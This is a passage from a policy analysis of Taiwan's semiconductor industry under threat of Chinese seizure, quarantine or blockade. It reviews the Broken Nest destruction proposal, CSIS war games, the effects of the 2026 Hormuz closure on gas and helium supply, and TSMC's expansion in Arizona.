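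China has made more progress with the older immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has started producing them. The plan is for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. The Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, told Sterling that American controls had created the business case for them. Chinese buyers may accept a worse machine if they expect to lose service on the Dutch one.

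Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in deposition and etching than in lithography. ChinaTalk judges their deposition and etching tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they could not quickly replace a whole fleet of foreign machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) likewise finds that these toolmakers sell well in both fields but are stuck at a handful of lithography machines a year. If China captured a TSMC factory, it could therefore increasingly do without Applied Materials and Lam Research, but it would depend on ASML into the 2030s.

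### Control without an invasion

Liu's argument about force does not cover a case in which China gained control while the factories kept running and deliveries kept arriving. Collins and Erickson describe such a case in *Silicon Hegemon* (2023), which they consider improbable but very damaging. In their scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It makes ships and aircraft stop at Chinese ports and airports for inspection, but Xi assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. Insurers keep most other traffic away. Taiwan runs short of food and fuel, and American forces do not intervene.

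On 1 August the heads of SMIC and China's state chip investment fund offer to buy 51% of TSMC. The exercises have cut TSMC's value from $700 billion to $300 billion, so the stake costs $153 billion instead of $357 billion. China will protect traffic to the island if TSMC and the Taiwanese government accept, but the exercises may go on for months if they refuse.

The purchase would be hard to carry out. Collins and Erickson note that American investors held 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei and 68% of the certificates traded in New York, and an American court could block sales made under military pressure. They recommend that Taiwan's government, already the largest shareholder through its National Development Fund, take a "golden share" that lets it veto any takeover. Taiwan stopped a Chinese state-backed company, Tsinghua Unigroup, from buying into three packaging firms after 2015.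 But a veto only helps if Taiwan's government is willing to use it. If Taipei accepted a political settlement with Beijing, China could also direct TSMC through laws and officials without buying any shares, much as it blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant.

Foreign governments would then have to decide whether ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers should keep serving the factories. After an invasion that decision would be fairly easy, because the fighting would probably have stopped production already. After a takeover without fighting, a ban would cut off chips that American and European companies were still receiving. Collins and Erickson find it very plausible that allied governments, and powerful interests in the United States, would refuse to give up those chips. They compare this with Russian oil, which the United States was slow to sanction because it feared higher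 prices at home. It did not sanction Russia's two largest oil companies until October 2025, more than three years into the war in Ukraine.

American rules might not automatically restrict a captured TSMC either. Under the ownership rule that affected Nexperia, TSMC would have faced the same restrictions as SMIC if SMIC had taken a majority stake in it. But the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China.

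The Netherlands would have a large influence on whether captured factories could run, because EUV service is the hardest input to replace. Its government is still resisting the MATCH Act, which Prime Minister Jetten has called "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns on 30 November. The Chinese state outlet has reason to play up the dispute, which doesn't show what the Dutch would do about Taiwan. ASML would also lose one of its largest customers if it refused to serve TSMC.

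Governments could also take a middle course and issue yearly licences, like those for the Korean plants in China, that let ASML repair TSMC's existing machines but not install better ones. The factories would keep supplying the world but gradually fall behind. The licensing governments could threaten to stop the repairs, and China could threaten to withhold chips. China would have the stronger position at first, because factories outside Taiwan could not replace those chips for years.

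Collins and Erickson think some of TSMC's engineers might refuse to work for a company that Beijing controlled, or quietly sabotage equipment, and that even slightly less careful work could devastate output. Many executives have American citizenship or children who do, and might leave. Others would probably stay, since their homes and families are in Taiwan and no other local employer could use their skills as well. If China took the island without a war, it would have time to offer them more money, and it could restrict their travel.

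## Whether the supply could be destroyed or blockaded

An army that captured TSMC's factories would struggle to run them, but stopping production would be much easier. China could destroy the factories to hurt its rivals, or ruin them while fighting for the island. Taiwan or the United States could destroy them to keep them out of Chinese hands. China could also quarantine the island, controlling what went in and out while leaving the factories undamaged. The machines and engineers would still be there after a quarantine, whereas the world would have to build replacements for bombed factories.

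### Shaking and bombing

Under the inequality drawn from Thompson's argument, whether China would gain from a deliberate strike depends on the American lead in AI and the harm from retaliation. An invasion might destroy the factories even if China wanted to keep them. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in a Rest of World interview, *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it* (Chandran, 2026), that if Chinese troops tried to take the factories intact, fighting or sabotage would most likely ruin them first.

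No enemy has attacked a leading-edge fab, so the nearest evidence comes from earthquakes. On 3 April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, with a magnitude above 7. TSMC evacuated some of its factories. More than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours, and the factories had fully recovered by the end of the third day. The company scrapped some unfinished wafers but reported no damage to its EUV machines. It put the loss at about NT$3 billion, or less than $100 million. A weaker earthquake in January 2025, closer to its southern factories, cost it about NT$5.3 billion.

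These recoveries are weak evidence of how quickly TSMC could recover from a war. The 2024 earthquake struck off the east coast, across the mountains from the factories, which TSMC had built to withstand shaking. Electricity, chemicals and spare parts kept arriving, and the engineers went back to work the same day. The recoveries do show that TSMC can restart quickly after a sudden stop if nothing important is broken, which matters for a quarantine or a short blockade.

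### The Broken Nest proposal

The best-known plan for deliberately destroying Taiwan's chip factories appeared in *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), a paper in a US Army journal. The plan was meant to deter an invasion by punishment, which means convincing the attacker that it would regret succeeding, rather than by denial, which means convincing the attacker that it would fail. McKinney and Harris thought denial no longer worked because Chinese forces could probably take the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that the army aimed to win within 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond.

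McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. To make the threat credible, Taiwan might install a mechanism that would destroy them automatically once it confirmed an invasion. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers and offer them refuge. Taiwan could also threaten China's own chip factories with missiles, while the United States prepared sanctions on chip exports to China and hinted that Japan, South Korea and Australia might get nuclear weapons. In return, Washington would assure Beijing that it did not support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris thought these measures could prevent an invasion without an American threat to fight China.

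McKinney and Harris's "Broken Nest" cites Sweden as a precedent for threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip plants to deter an invasion. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded, and Germany never did. But Sweden also sold Germany millions of tonnes of ore a year for most of the war, which strengthened the threat because Germany stood to lose a supply it already had. China could buy most Taiwanese chips when the paper was written, but American controls have since cut it off from the best AI processors, so it has less supply to lose.

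China also depends less on imported chips than *Broken Nest* implies. The paper says China made 6% of the chips it used in 2020, but that figure covers only Chinese-owned companies. Including foreign-owned plants in China, the share was about 16%, and Chinese companies have since built many factories for older types of chips. Losing TSMC would still hurt China badly, but less than before.

A threat to destroy one's own largest industry is also hard to believe. If Taiwan were about to lose a war, its leaders would have to decide whether to leave the survivors a chip industry. The automatic mechanism is meant to remove that choice, but it would also prevent leaders from stopping the destruction after a false alarm, and it would not help against a quarantine, in which no troops land.

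The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan would need TSMC's chips to make missiles during the war, and that an embargo on chips for China would work better. The point about missiles is weak for a short war, because chips take months to make and wafers started after the invasion would probably come too late. The case for an embargo is stronger, because governments could lift it later.

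McKinney and Harris concede that none of their punishments would be enough alone. Some object that Beijing would accept any loss to gain Taiwan, but they reply that it has other goals, such as modernising the country by 2035 and becoming a great modern power by 2049. A ruined economy would prevent both. Their argument therefore depends on Chinese leaders weighing unification against growth, and Sacks doubts that economic losses would sway them.

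### The French fleet and Taipei's answer

Robert O'Brien, President Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, took up the idea in 2023. He compared destroying the factories to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany, as Sacks recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations. In July 1940 a British squadron reached Mers-el-Kébir in French Algeria and gave the French admiral several choices, including joining Britain, sailing to a distant port and sinking his own ships. When he refused, the British opened fire, killing nearly 1,300 French sailors, sinking one battleship and damaging others. Another battleship escaped to France.

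The comparison is less encouraging than O'Brien intended. In 1940 Britain attacked the forces of a country that had been its ally two weeks earlier, and the French government broke off relations. The French navy had promised never to let Germany have the ships. The British could not have known that the promise would hold, and they were right that a great deal depended on it. But when German troops reached the main French base at Toulon in November 1942, the crews sank the fleet themselves. The equivalent in Taiwan would be TSMC's engineers disabling their own machines.

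Sacks thinks that withholding supplies would be enough, and that talk of destruction gives Beijing a propaganda theme. After Taiwan's president gave O'Brien an award, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the president's party had been "selling Taiwan away". Sacks adds that people may be less willing to fight for their country if they hear that it must be wrecked to be saved. His argument is strongest against announcing such a plan in peacetime and weaker against a secret plan, although a secret plan could not deter anyone.

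Taiwan's government has rejected the idea of destroying the factories. Its National Security Bureau had already called destruction unnecessary, for much the same reasons as Sacks. In May 2023 an American congressman, Seth Moulton, said that threatening to blow up TSMC was one idea under discussion in Washington. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that the armed forces existed to defend the island and would not tolerate anyone blowing up its facilities. An American plan to bomb the factories would therefore have to allow for resistance from Taiwanese troops.

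### A quarantine

In a quarantine, China's coast guard and customs officers would control Taiwan's shipping, and Beijing could present this as law enforcement on its own territory. Freymann calls the silicon shield real but overrated, mainly because China has this option. China could inspect every ship leaving Kaohsiung, Taiwan's largest port, without attacking a factory. TSMC could keep making chips but export them only with China's permission. Beijing could release orders for friendly countries and hold back Nvidia's. China would then be a controlling state for TSMC's chips, as the United States already is, although it would not own the plants or govern Taiwan.

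The inspectors at Kaohsiung in Freymann's example would catch few finished chips, because the chips are small and valuable and most leave Taiwan by air. A coast guard crew cannot board an airliner in flight, so China would first have to make aircraft land at its own airports, probably with fighters to back up the demand. That would look much less like a customs inspection.

Shipping matters more for Taiwan's imports than for its chip exports. Taiwan's fuel and most of its industrial chemicals arrive by sea, so China could block tankers unless Taipei accepted conditions on where the chips went. During the energy crisis of 2026, Beijing told the Taiwanese that unification would bring "full interconnection" and solve their gas and electricity shortages, according to Simorre's (2026) memo for the French institute Ifri, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*.

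It is uncertain whether a quarantine could stay selective. Shipping companies and insurers might stay away despite Beijing's promises, which would in practice put the island under a blockade. Both a near-total stoppage and a selective blockade have occurred at the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Persian Gulf's oil and gas passes. Labh (2026), in *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz*, describes how Iran stopped nearly all traffic through the strait in 2026 with mines and strikes on ships. The United States then blocked Iranian vessels and goods, and later extended this to Iranian-linked cargo across the Indian Ocean. A strong navy can evidently sort cargo by origin, but for other trade to continue, sellers and insurers also have to trust its assurances.

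The United States could respond with export controls that deny TSMC's chips to China. Freymann doubts that this would work well. Smugglers can easily move chips through third countries such as Malaysia, and the controls would need the cooperation of European and Japanese companies that depend on Chinese customers. Each side could keep many of the chips from the other, leaving ordinary buyers with few from either side.

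### Blockade war games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games that Cancian and his colleagues ran for CSIS. Every game starts with China announcing an exclusion zone around Taiwan. Ships have to stop at Chinese ports for inspection and approval, and those that refuse risk search, seizure or attack. The games differ in how far each side then escalates.

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
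|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board and seize merchant ships without firing | Taiwan uses force only in and just beyond its own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks forces that interfere with shipping anywhere in the zone |
| 3 | Warships and aircraft openly attack merchant ships and escorts | American forces join the fighting inside the zone |
| 4 | China also attacks Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan | The United States also attacks outside the zone, including mainland China |

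In 21 games the researchers fixed a level of escalation for each side and left out the most lopsided pairings. In the other five, the players could escalate freely. For each game the researchers worked out which merchant ships would be willing and available, how many would get through, and how their cargo would affect Taiwan's economy each week. The games simulated 20 weeks, according to Defense News (2025).

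In war games of a Chinese blockade, Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade that used only the coast guard and militia, but they struggled once China used even limited military force. Without American intervention, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships bound for the island, even when the United States kept Taiwan supplied with munitions. When American forces did intervene, convoys usually kept the island supplied, often with heavy losses. Almost every game produced casualties, which reached the thousands even at low levels of escalation. Two of the five free-play games ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

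The problem was energy rather than food. Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about ten days in every game, and electricity production could fall to 20% of normal. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* gives actual reserves for 2026 that are close to the games' figures.

| Fuel | Share of Taiwan's electricity, 2025 | Reserve in 2026 | When it ran out in the games |
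|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 48% | 12 days | About 10 days |
| Coal | 35% | 40 days | 7 weeks |
| Oil | Under 5% | 140 days of crude | 20 weeks |

Renewables provided another 13%. The last nuclear reactor, which provided the remaining 1%, closed in May 2025. Without gas or coal, Taiwan would have about a sixth of its normal electricity.

CSIS assumes that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops when electricity falls to 20% of normal. This is a judgement about how the government would ration power, because the remaining supply could still run TSMC. The company uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, so it would need almost half of what remained, and hospitals, water pumps and the army would come first. While Taiwan's coal lasted, about half the normal supply would be left, and TSMC would need about a sixth of it. The government might then keep some fabs running in the hope that foreign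 customers would press for the blockade to end.

The games don't estimate how likely a blockade is, they leave out nuclear weapons, and they assume that Taiwan resists. A government that expected to run out of gas in ten days might start negotiating on the first day, and China would then get what it wanted without the conflict the games simulate. The main warning for Beijing is that limited measures did not keep losses low. The researchers concluded that a blockade was not low-risk either, and that it was a poor way to prepare for an invasion because it alerted other countries and used up forces.

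### What the closure of Hormuz did

The war with Iran partly tested Taiwan's supplies. Qatar supplied about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas in 2025, enough for 16% of the island's electricity, and all of it had to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian strikes in March also damaged Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar liquefies its gas. Simorre reports that the damage cut Qatar's export capacity by about 17% and that repairs could take three to five years.

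No Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May, according to S&P Global. American deliveries more than tripled, from 0.44 million tonnes in March–May 2025 to 1.33 million in the same months of 2026. Taiwan's state-owned importer also took over cargoes bound for Japan and South Korea, reportedly by agreement with both countries. By May the government had secured enough gas to last through September and reported no shortages of electricity or oil since the war began, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

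This sharply raised Taiwan's fuel costs. The Asian spot price of gas rose from $10 or $11 per million British thermal units in late February to more than $25 in early March. In April the economy ministry expected the importer's extra costs for oil and gas to reach about $6.5 billion by midyear. The state power company later estimated its own extra fuel costs for 2026 at more than NT$120 billion, or $3.77 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The government absorbed most of the increase instead of passing it on to households and factories.

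Chipmakers had more reason to worry about helium, which companies extract from some natural gas fields. Fabs use it for cooling and finding leaks, and nothing can replace it on a large scale. Taiwan got about 86% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Four years earlier, Qatar's share of the island's rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium, had been 46%, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. South Korea got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar, according to Tom's Hardware.

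Helium is also hard to stockpile. Companies ship it as a liquid at −269°C, and even special containers hold it for only about 45 days before it boils away, according to VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026). Around 200 of these containers were reportedly stuck near the strait early in the crisis. The spot price tripled, and in early November about 30% of the world's supply was still missing, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

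Even so, the leading chipmakers kept working, and TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record in the second quarter. Ten weeks into the war, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses and had large stocks. Samsung and SK hynix reported limited stocks but had American suppliers. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

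Smaller firms had a harder time. A Taiwanese chip analyst quoted by Simorre said that makers of older chips, many of which cannot recycle helium, faced longer delivery times and shrinking profits. The rise in helium prices mattered less for expensive chips, because helium is a tiny part of their cost. Some in the industry expected a real shortage if the strait stayed closed past the third or fourth quarter.

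Taiwan coped with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz because ships could still reach it. It lost one supplier, then outbid other buyers and borrowed from its neighbours. A blockade would cut off all its suppliers at once, including those that stepped in this time, and its gas reserve would last only 12 days. The closure is, however, evidence against predictions that chipmaking would collapse as soon as one essential input ran short. Companies recycled more, found other sources and paid higher prices, and they would do the same in a quarantine that let some cargo through.

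### How long it would take to rebuild

If the factories survived, recovery could start as soon as cargo arrived, as it did after the earthquakes. If they did not, chipmakers would have to build and equip new ones. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older chips, took a little under three years. A company working quickly with experienced builders might need only two, so two to three years is a reasonable range for one factory.

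The machines would probably take longer, because many factories would need them at once. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025. It does not publish how many stand in Taiwan. TSMC has said that it owned a little over half of those installed worldwide, and ASML's deliveries imply a world total of a little under 300 by the end of 2025. That puts about 150 in Taiwan, with a margin of perhaps 30 either way. The time to replace them is

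years = machines lost / machines ASML can send each year

| Machines lost | All of 50 a year | Half of 50 a year | All of 80 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 150 | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 180 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 2.3 years |

Sending every machine to replace Taiwan's losses would leave none for Samsung, Intel, SK hynix or Micron, the companies best placed to use them, to expand. The middle column is therefore more realistic unless ASML's output rises a great deal. ASML has been adding capacity, but Zeiss needs months to make each mirror, so output could not jump in the first year. Makers of AI processors would probably get the first new capacity because they pay the most, and supply for phones and cars would recover later.

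The estimate also assumes that the engineers survive and are free to work elsewhere. *Broken Nest* suggests that the allies evacuate them, which may be its most useful suggestion because it would help no matter who destroyed the factories. TSMC's engineers could rebuild in Arizona or Japan, much as the Oranienburg specialists did in the Soviet Union.

### What it would cost

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) cites a Bloomberg forecast that a Chinese air and sea blockade would lower world output by 5%, about as much as the 2008–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic did. A war between the United States and China would lower it by nearly 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so these losses would be about $6 trillion and almost $12 trillion. After Taiwan, the European Union and Southeast Asia would be among the worst affected.

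These are rough forecasts of events with no precedent. They include the effects on trade and finance as well as the loss of chips, so they do not measure what the factories alone are worth. The losses depend heavily on how quickly buyers could switch to other chips. For many products switching would be slow, because a manufacturer that changes suppliers may have to alter its designs and software and get them certified again. The helium shortage showed that companies can adapt faster than pundits expect, but they could buy helium elsewhere, and no other company has the capacity to replace TSMC's best chips. Even if the blockade forecast were five times the actual loss, the world would lose more than $1 trillion.

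### Chips in use and bombs in storage

An attack on a factory stops new production but leaves customers with the stock they already have. A stock of nuclear weapons lasts a long time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 decays far more slowly. Scientists advising the American government concluded in 2006 that most plutonium warhead cores would last at least a century. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in the late 1980s, and it still has thousands of warheads. The main exception is tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Its half-life is about 12 years, so the United States has to keep making it.

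AI chips stay in use for years rather than decades, because some fail and companies replace others with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years.

| Product | What happens if supply stops | How long the stock stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium in warheads | The arsenal stops growing | Many decades |
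| Tritium in warheads | The weapons gradually lose power | Several years without a refill |
| Reactor fuel | The reactor shuts down when it can't refuel | One to two years, plus any fuel in store |
| AI chips | Data centres keep running but stop expanding | About five years, less at the frontier |

Without new chips, an AI company would mostly lose growth. Suppose its computing power would normally double every year but would instead shrink by 10% a year.

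| Years without new chips | Computing power, if it was 100 at the start | What it would have been | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 200 | 45% |
| 2 | 81 | 400 | 20% |
| 3 | 73 | 800 | 9% |

After three years the company would still have almost three-quarters of its original computing power, and could run the models it had already trained. But it would have less than a tenth of the computing power it had planned to have by then. Factories outside Taiwan would make the real shortfall smaller, and better algorithms would let companies do more with the chips they had.

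This slow decline makes a strike on TSMC less useful to China, at least at first, than a strike on data centres would be. American companies would still have more chips, so they would keep their lead for a year or two. The gap would narrow only as American chips wore out and China's own factories added to its stock of less capable processors. If the Chinese government feared an American breakthrough within months, it could not prevent it by destroying TSMC's factories.

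A blockade would delay chip supply more than permanently reduce it. If it stopped production for 20 weeks, the length of the CSIS games, AI companies would miss almost five months of deliveries. If the unfinished wafers also spoiled, the fabs would need to start new ones, and the first chips would come out about four months after the power returned. The companies would then be roughly nine months behind their plans.

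## Whether moving production to the United States removes the weakness

American officials want to make far more AI chips at home, so that a war or blockade in Asia could not cut off the supply. A Chinese landing force could not reach a factory in Arizona, just as the Soviet army could not reach the American enrichment plants in 1965. The president could also order the factory to put military customers first.

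### Lutnick's demand for half

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, made the case for producing chips at home in a television interview in September 2025. Referring to Taiwan's share of advanced chips, he asked, "if you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" He meant that ships or aircraft would have to carry the chips out of a war zone just when American forces needed them. With half of production at home, he said, the United States could do what it needed to do, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In another interview, quoted in War on the Rocks (2025), he asked, "If you can't make your own chips, how can you defend yourself?"

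In his silicon shield argument, Addison expected the United States to defend Taiwan because it needed the chips, but Lutnick thought this heavy dependence made Taiwan harder to defend. Lutnick said Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defence unless much of the production moved to the United States, Chung reported in the South China Morning Post. Lutnick added that even an equal split would leave the United States reliant on Taiwan.

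Because chips take months to make, his argument applies better to a long war or blockade than to a short war.

It was never clear what Lutnick wanted half of. According to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025), he meant half of American demand, while Chung described an even split of production between the two countries. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025 came from customers based in North America. Half of their orders would therefore be about 37% of the company's business, well under half of its production. According to Quartz, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government had never agreed to a 50-50 split.

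### The January 2026 agreement

The United States and Taiwan signed a trade and investment deal on 15 January 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* sets out the terms. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, which are promises to repay lenders if a company can't. The guarantees help companies borrow but are not spending, so adding the two sums overstates the deal.

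In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised better terms under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. A Taiwanese company that is building an American chip factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the Section 232 duty. Once the factory is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

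Suppose the factory can process 20,000 wafers a month. During construction the company could bring in chips from 50,000 Taiwanese wafers a month duty-free. Afterwards it could bring in 30,000 and make 20,000 in the United States, so

American-made share = 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%

This matches the Trump administration's target of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of the president's term in January 2029. The quota doesn't force companies to reach 40%, because they can import more and pay the duty.

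The incentive to move production was still weak in late 2026. Cheng said on 26 November that Washington had not yet announced its chip tariff rate, though Taiwan had secured a 15% ceiling on the tariff for imports above the quota (台灣大紀元, *232關稅尚未公布 鄭麗君：半導體配額內零關稅、無人機輸美全球最低*, 2026). A 2025 article in War on the Rocks had warned that tariff waivers would work only with enforceable production benchmarks and measures to increase demand for American-made chips. The quota is more generous while a factory is under construction than after it opens, so a company has little reason to finish quickly unless the government enforces the timetable.

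The tariffs would also have to last. American factories cost TSMC more to build and run, and the company has told investors that its plants abroad will lower its profit margins for years. The United States once had its own uranium enrichment plants too, but cheaper foreign suppliers took their customers and the country came to depend on Russia. The Commerce Department puts the American share of world chipmaking at 37% in 1990 and under 10% in 2024. That decline happened mostly in peacetime and for commercial reasons.

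### What is running in Arizona

TSMC says its planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credited the January deal for the latest $100 billion, which came in July 2026. The White House put the total at $365 billion when President Trump attended a groundbreaking on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

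TSMC's plan for Arizona now covers ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). One of the ten fabs is making chips.

In the table, N4, N3 and N2 are TSMC's 4-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes, and A16 and A14 are the 1.6- and 1.4-nanometre processes that come next. The dates for installing machines come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The 2028 date for packaging and the 2030 date for fabs 4 to 6 come from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026).

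| Plant | Process | Progress by early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 | Working | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | N3 | Building finished in 2025, machines due to arrive from October 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | N2 and A16 | Under construction, machines due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | Not yet clear | Site preparation had begun by July | Reportedly 2030 |
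| Fab 5 | A14, according to Trump | Ground broken on 4 December | No official date, reportedly 2030 |
| Fab 6 | Not yet clear | Planned | Reportedly 2030 |
| Fabs 7 to 10 | N2 or newer | Announced in July | No date |
| Two packaging plants | Advanced packaging | Early work on the first | Reportedly 2028 |

The first fab's yields, the share of its chips that are usable, are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix, but the fab is small. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. If all of them were the size of an iPhone processor, which fits 500 to 600 to a wafer, they would take about 14,000 to 17,000 wafers a month. This is a rough estimate, because many of the chips are probably smaller and Apple is only one customer. TSMC's 3-nanometre process alone has a capacity of about 165,000 wafers a month, nearly all of it in Taiwan.

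TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but expects volume production only in the second half of 2027, because engineers have to install the machines, tune the process and let customers test their designs on the new line. TSMC had planned to start in 2028 but moved the date forward when American customers asked it to, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

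According to China Money Network's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026), Lutnick said at the December ceremony that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used were made at home when Trump took office, and that the share would rise to 40% and then 50%. TSMC will probably have two of its Arizona fabs in volume production by January 2029, perhaps three. In 2022 it expected the first two to make about 50,000 wafers a month combined, less than a third of its current 3-nanometre capacity. Other companies would have to make a very large contribution for the share to reach 40% by January 2029.

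### Intel and Samsung

Intel and Samsung are the only companies besides TSMC that can make chips at this level in the United States. Intel began producing chips on its 18A process, roughly a 2-nanometre generation, in Arizona in 2025, starting with its own laptop processors. Samsung has a fab in Taylor, Texas, and signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in July 2025 to make AI chips there. Neither company has shown that it can make large AI processors for outside customers at close to TSMC's volume.

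Chai Huan-hsin, a Taiwanese industry analyst, expects the competition to grow and says it could make Taiwan less important. He listed Intel's 18A fabs and its planned next process, Samsung's Texas plant, and possibly Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk has proposed, as rivals. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported his remarks (程, 2026, *嫌台湾太远，美军方砸钱推芯片回流*).

Intel has a security advantage for the United States over TSMC's Arizona plants because it develops its processes in Oregon, so its factories could keep improving if Taiwan were lost. Whether Nvidia and other designers would trust Intel with their best chips is a commercial question. Moving a design from one company's process to another's can take a year or more, so a customer that waited for a war to switch would get little help from Intel in the first year.

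### What Taipei keeps at home

Taiwan's government limits what TSMC can make in Arizona, though it has not tried to stop the project. After the company announced its extra $100 billion in July, the Cabinet promised to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Under the limit, which Taiwanese officials have described as "N-2", a factory abroad may use only processes at least two generations older than the newest in Taiwan.

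| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | Late 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| N3 | December 2022 | Second half of 2027 | About 5 years |
| N2 | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade | Up to 5 years |
| A14 | 2028, planned | No date | Unknown |

TSMC has since said it will make A14 chips in Arizona, as Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports. That could conflict with the N-2 limit, because TSMC introduces a new generation every two to three years, and a process two generations newer than A14 would not be running in Taiwan until about 2032 at the earliest. Taiwanese officials could allow A14 sooner without abandoning the rule by counting improved versions of a process as new generations, and Washington has a reason to press them to do so.

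Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that the United States was also unlikely to match TSMC's production capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). He cited plans for 16 fabs on the island, along with advanced packaging plants, according to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026).

In October Trump said the United States would soon have half the world's chip capacity. Kung replied that he didn't know how the president had worked this out, and repeated his own forecast that Taiwan would still make 70 to 80% of the world's chips in 2035. He must have meant advanced chips, since Taiwan has only about a fifth of total chipmaking capacity. If so, Taiwan's share would fall only 10 to 20 percentage points from the roughly 90% that analysts usually estimate today, despite the American factories.

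Kung's forecast and Lutnick's target are hard to reconcile. If American customers continue to buy about three-quarters of the most advanced chips, producing half of their purchases in the United States would take about 37% of world production. Kung expects all countries outside Taiwan to make 20 to 30% combined. Both men have reasons to favor their numbers, since Lutnick is defending a trade policy and Kung has to reassure voters who fear losing the industry. Kung's forecast fits the construction dates better.

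### What the United States would still import

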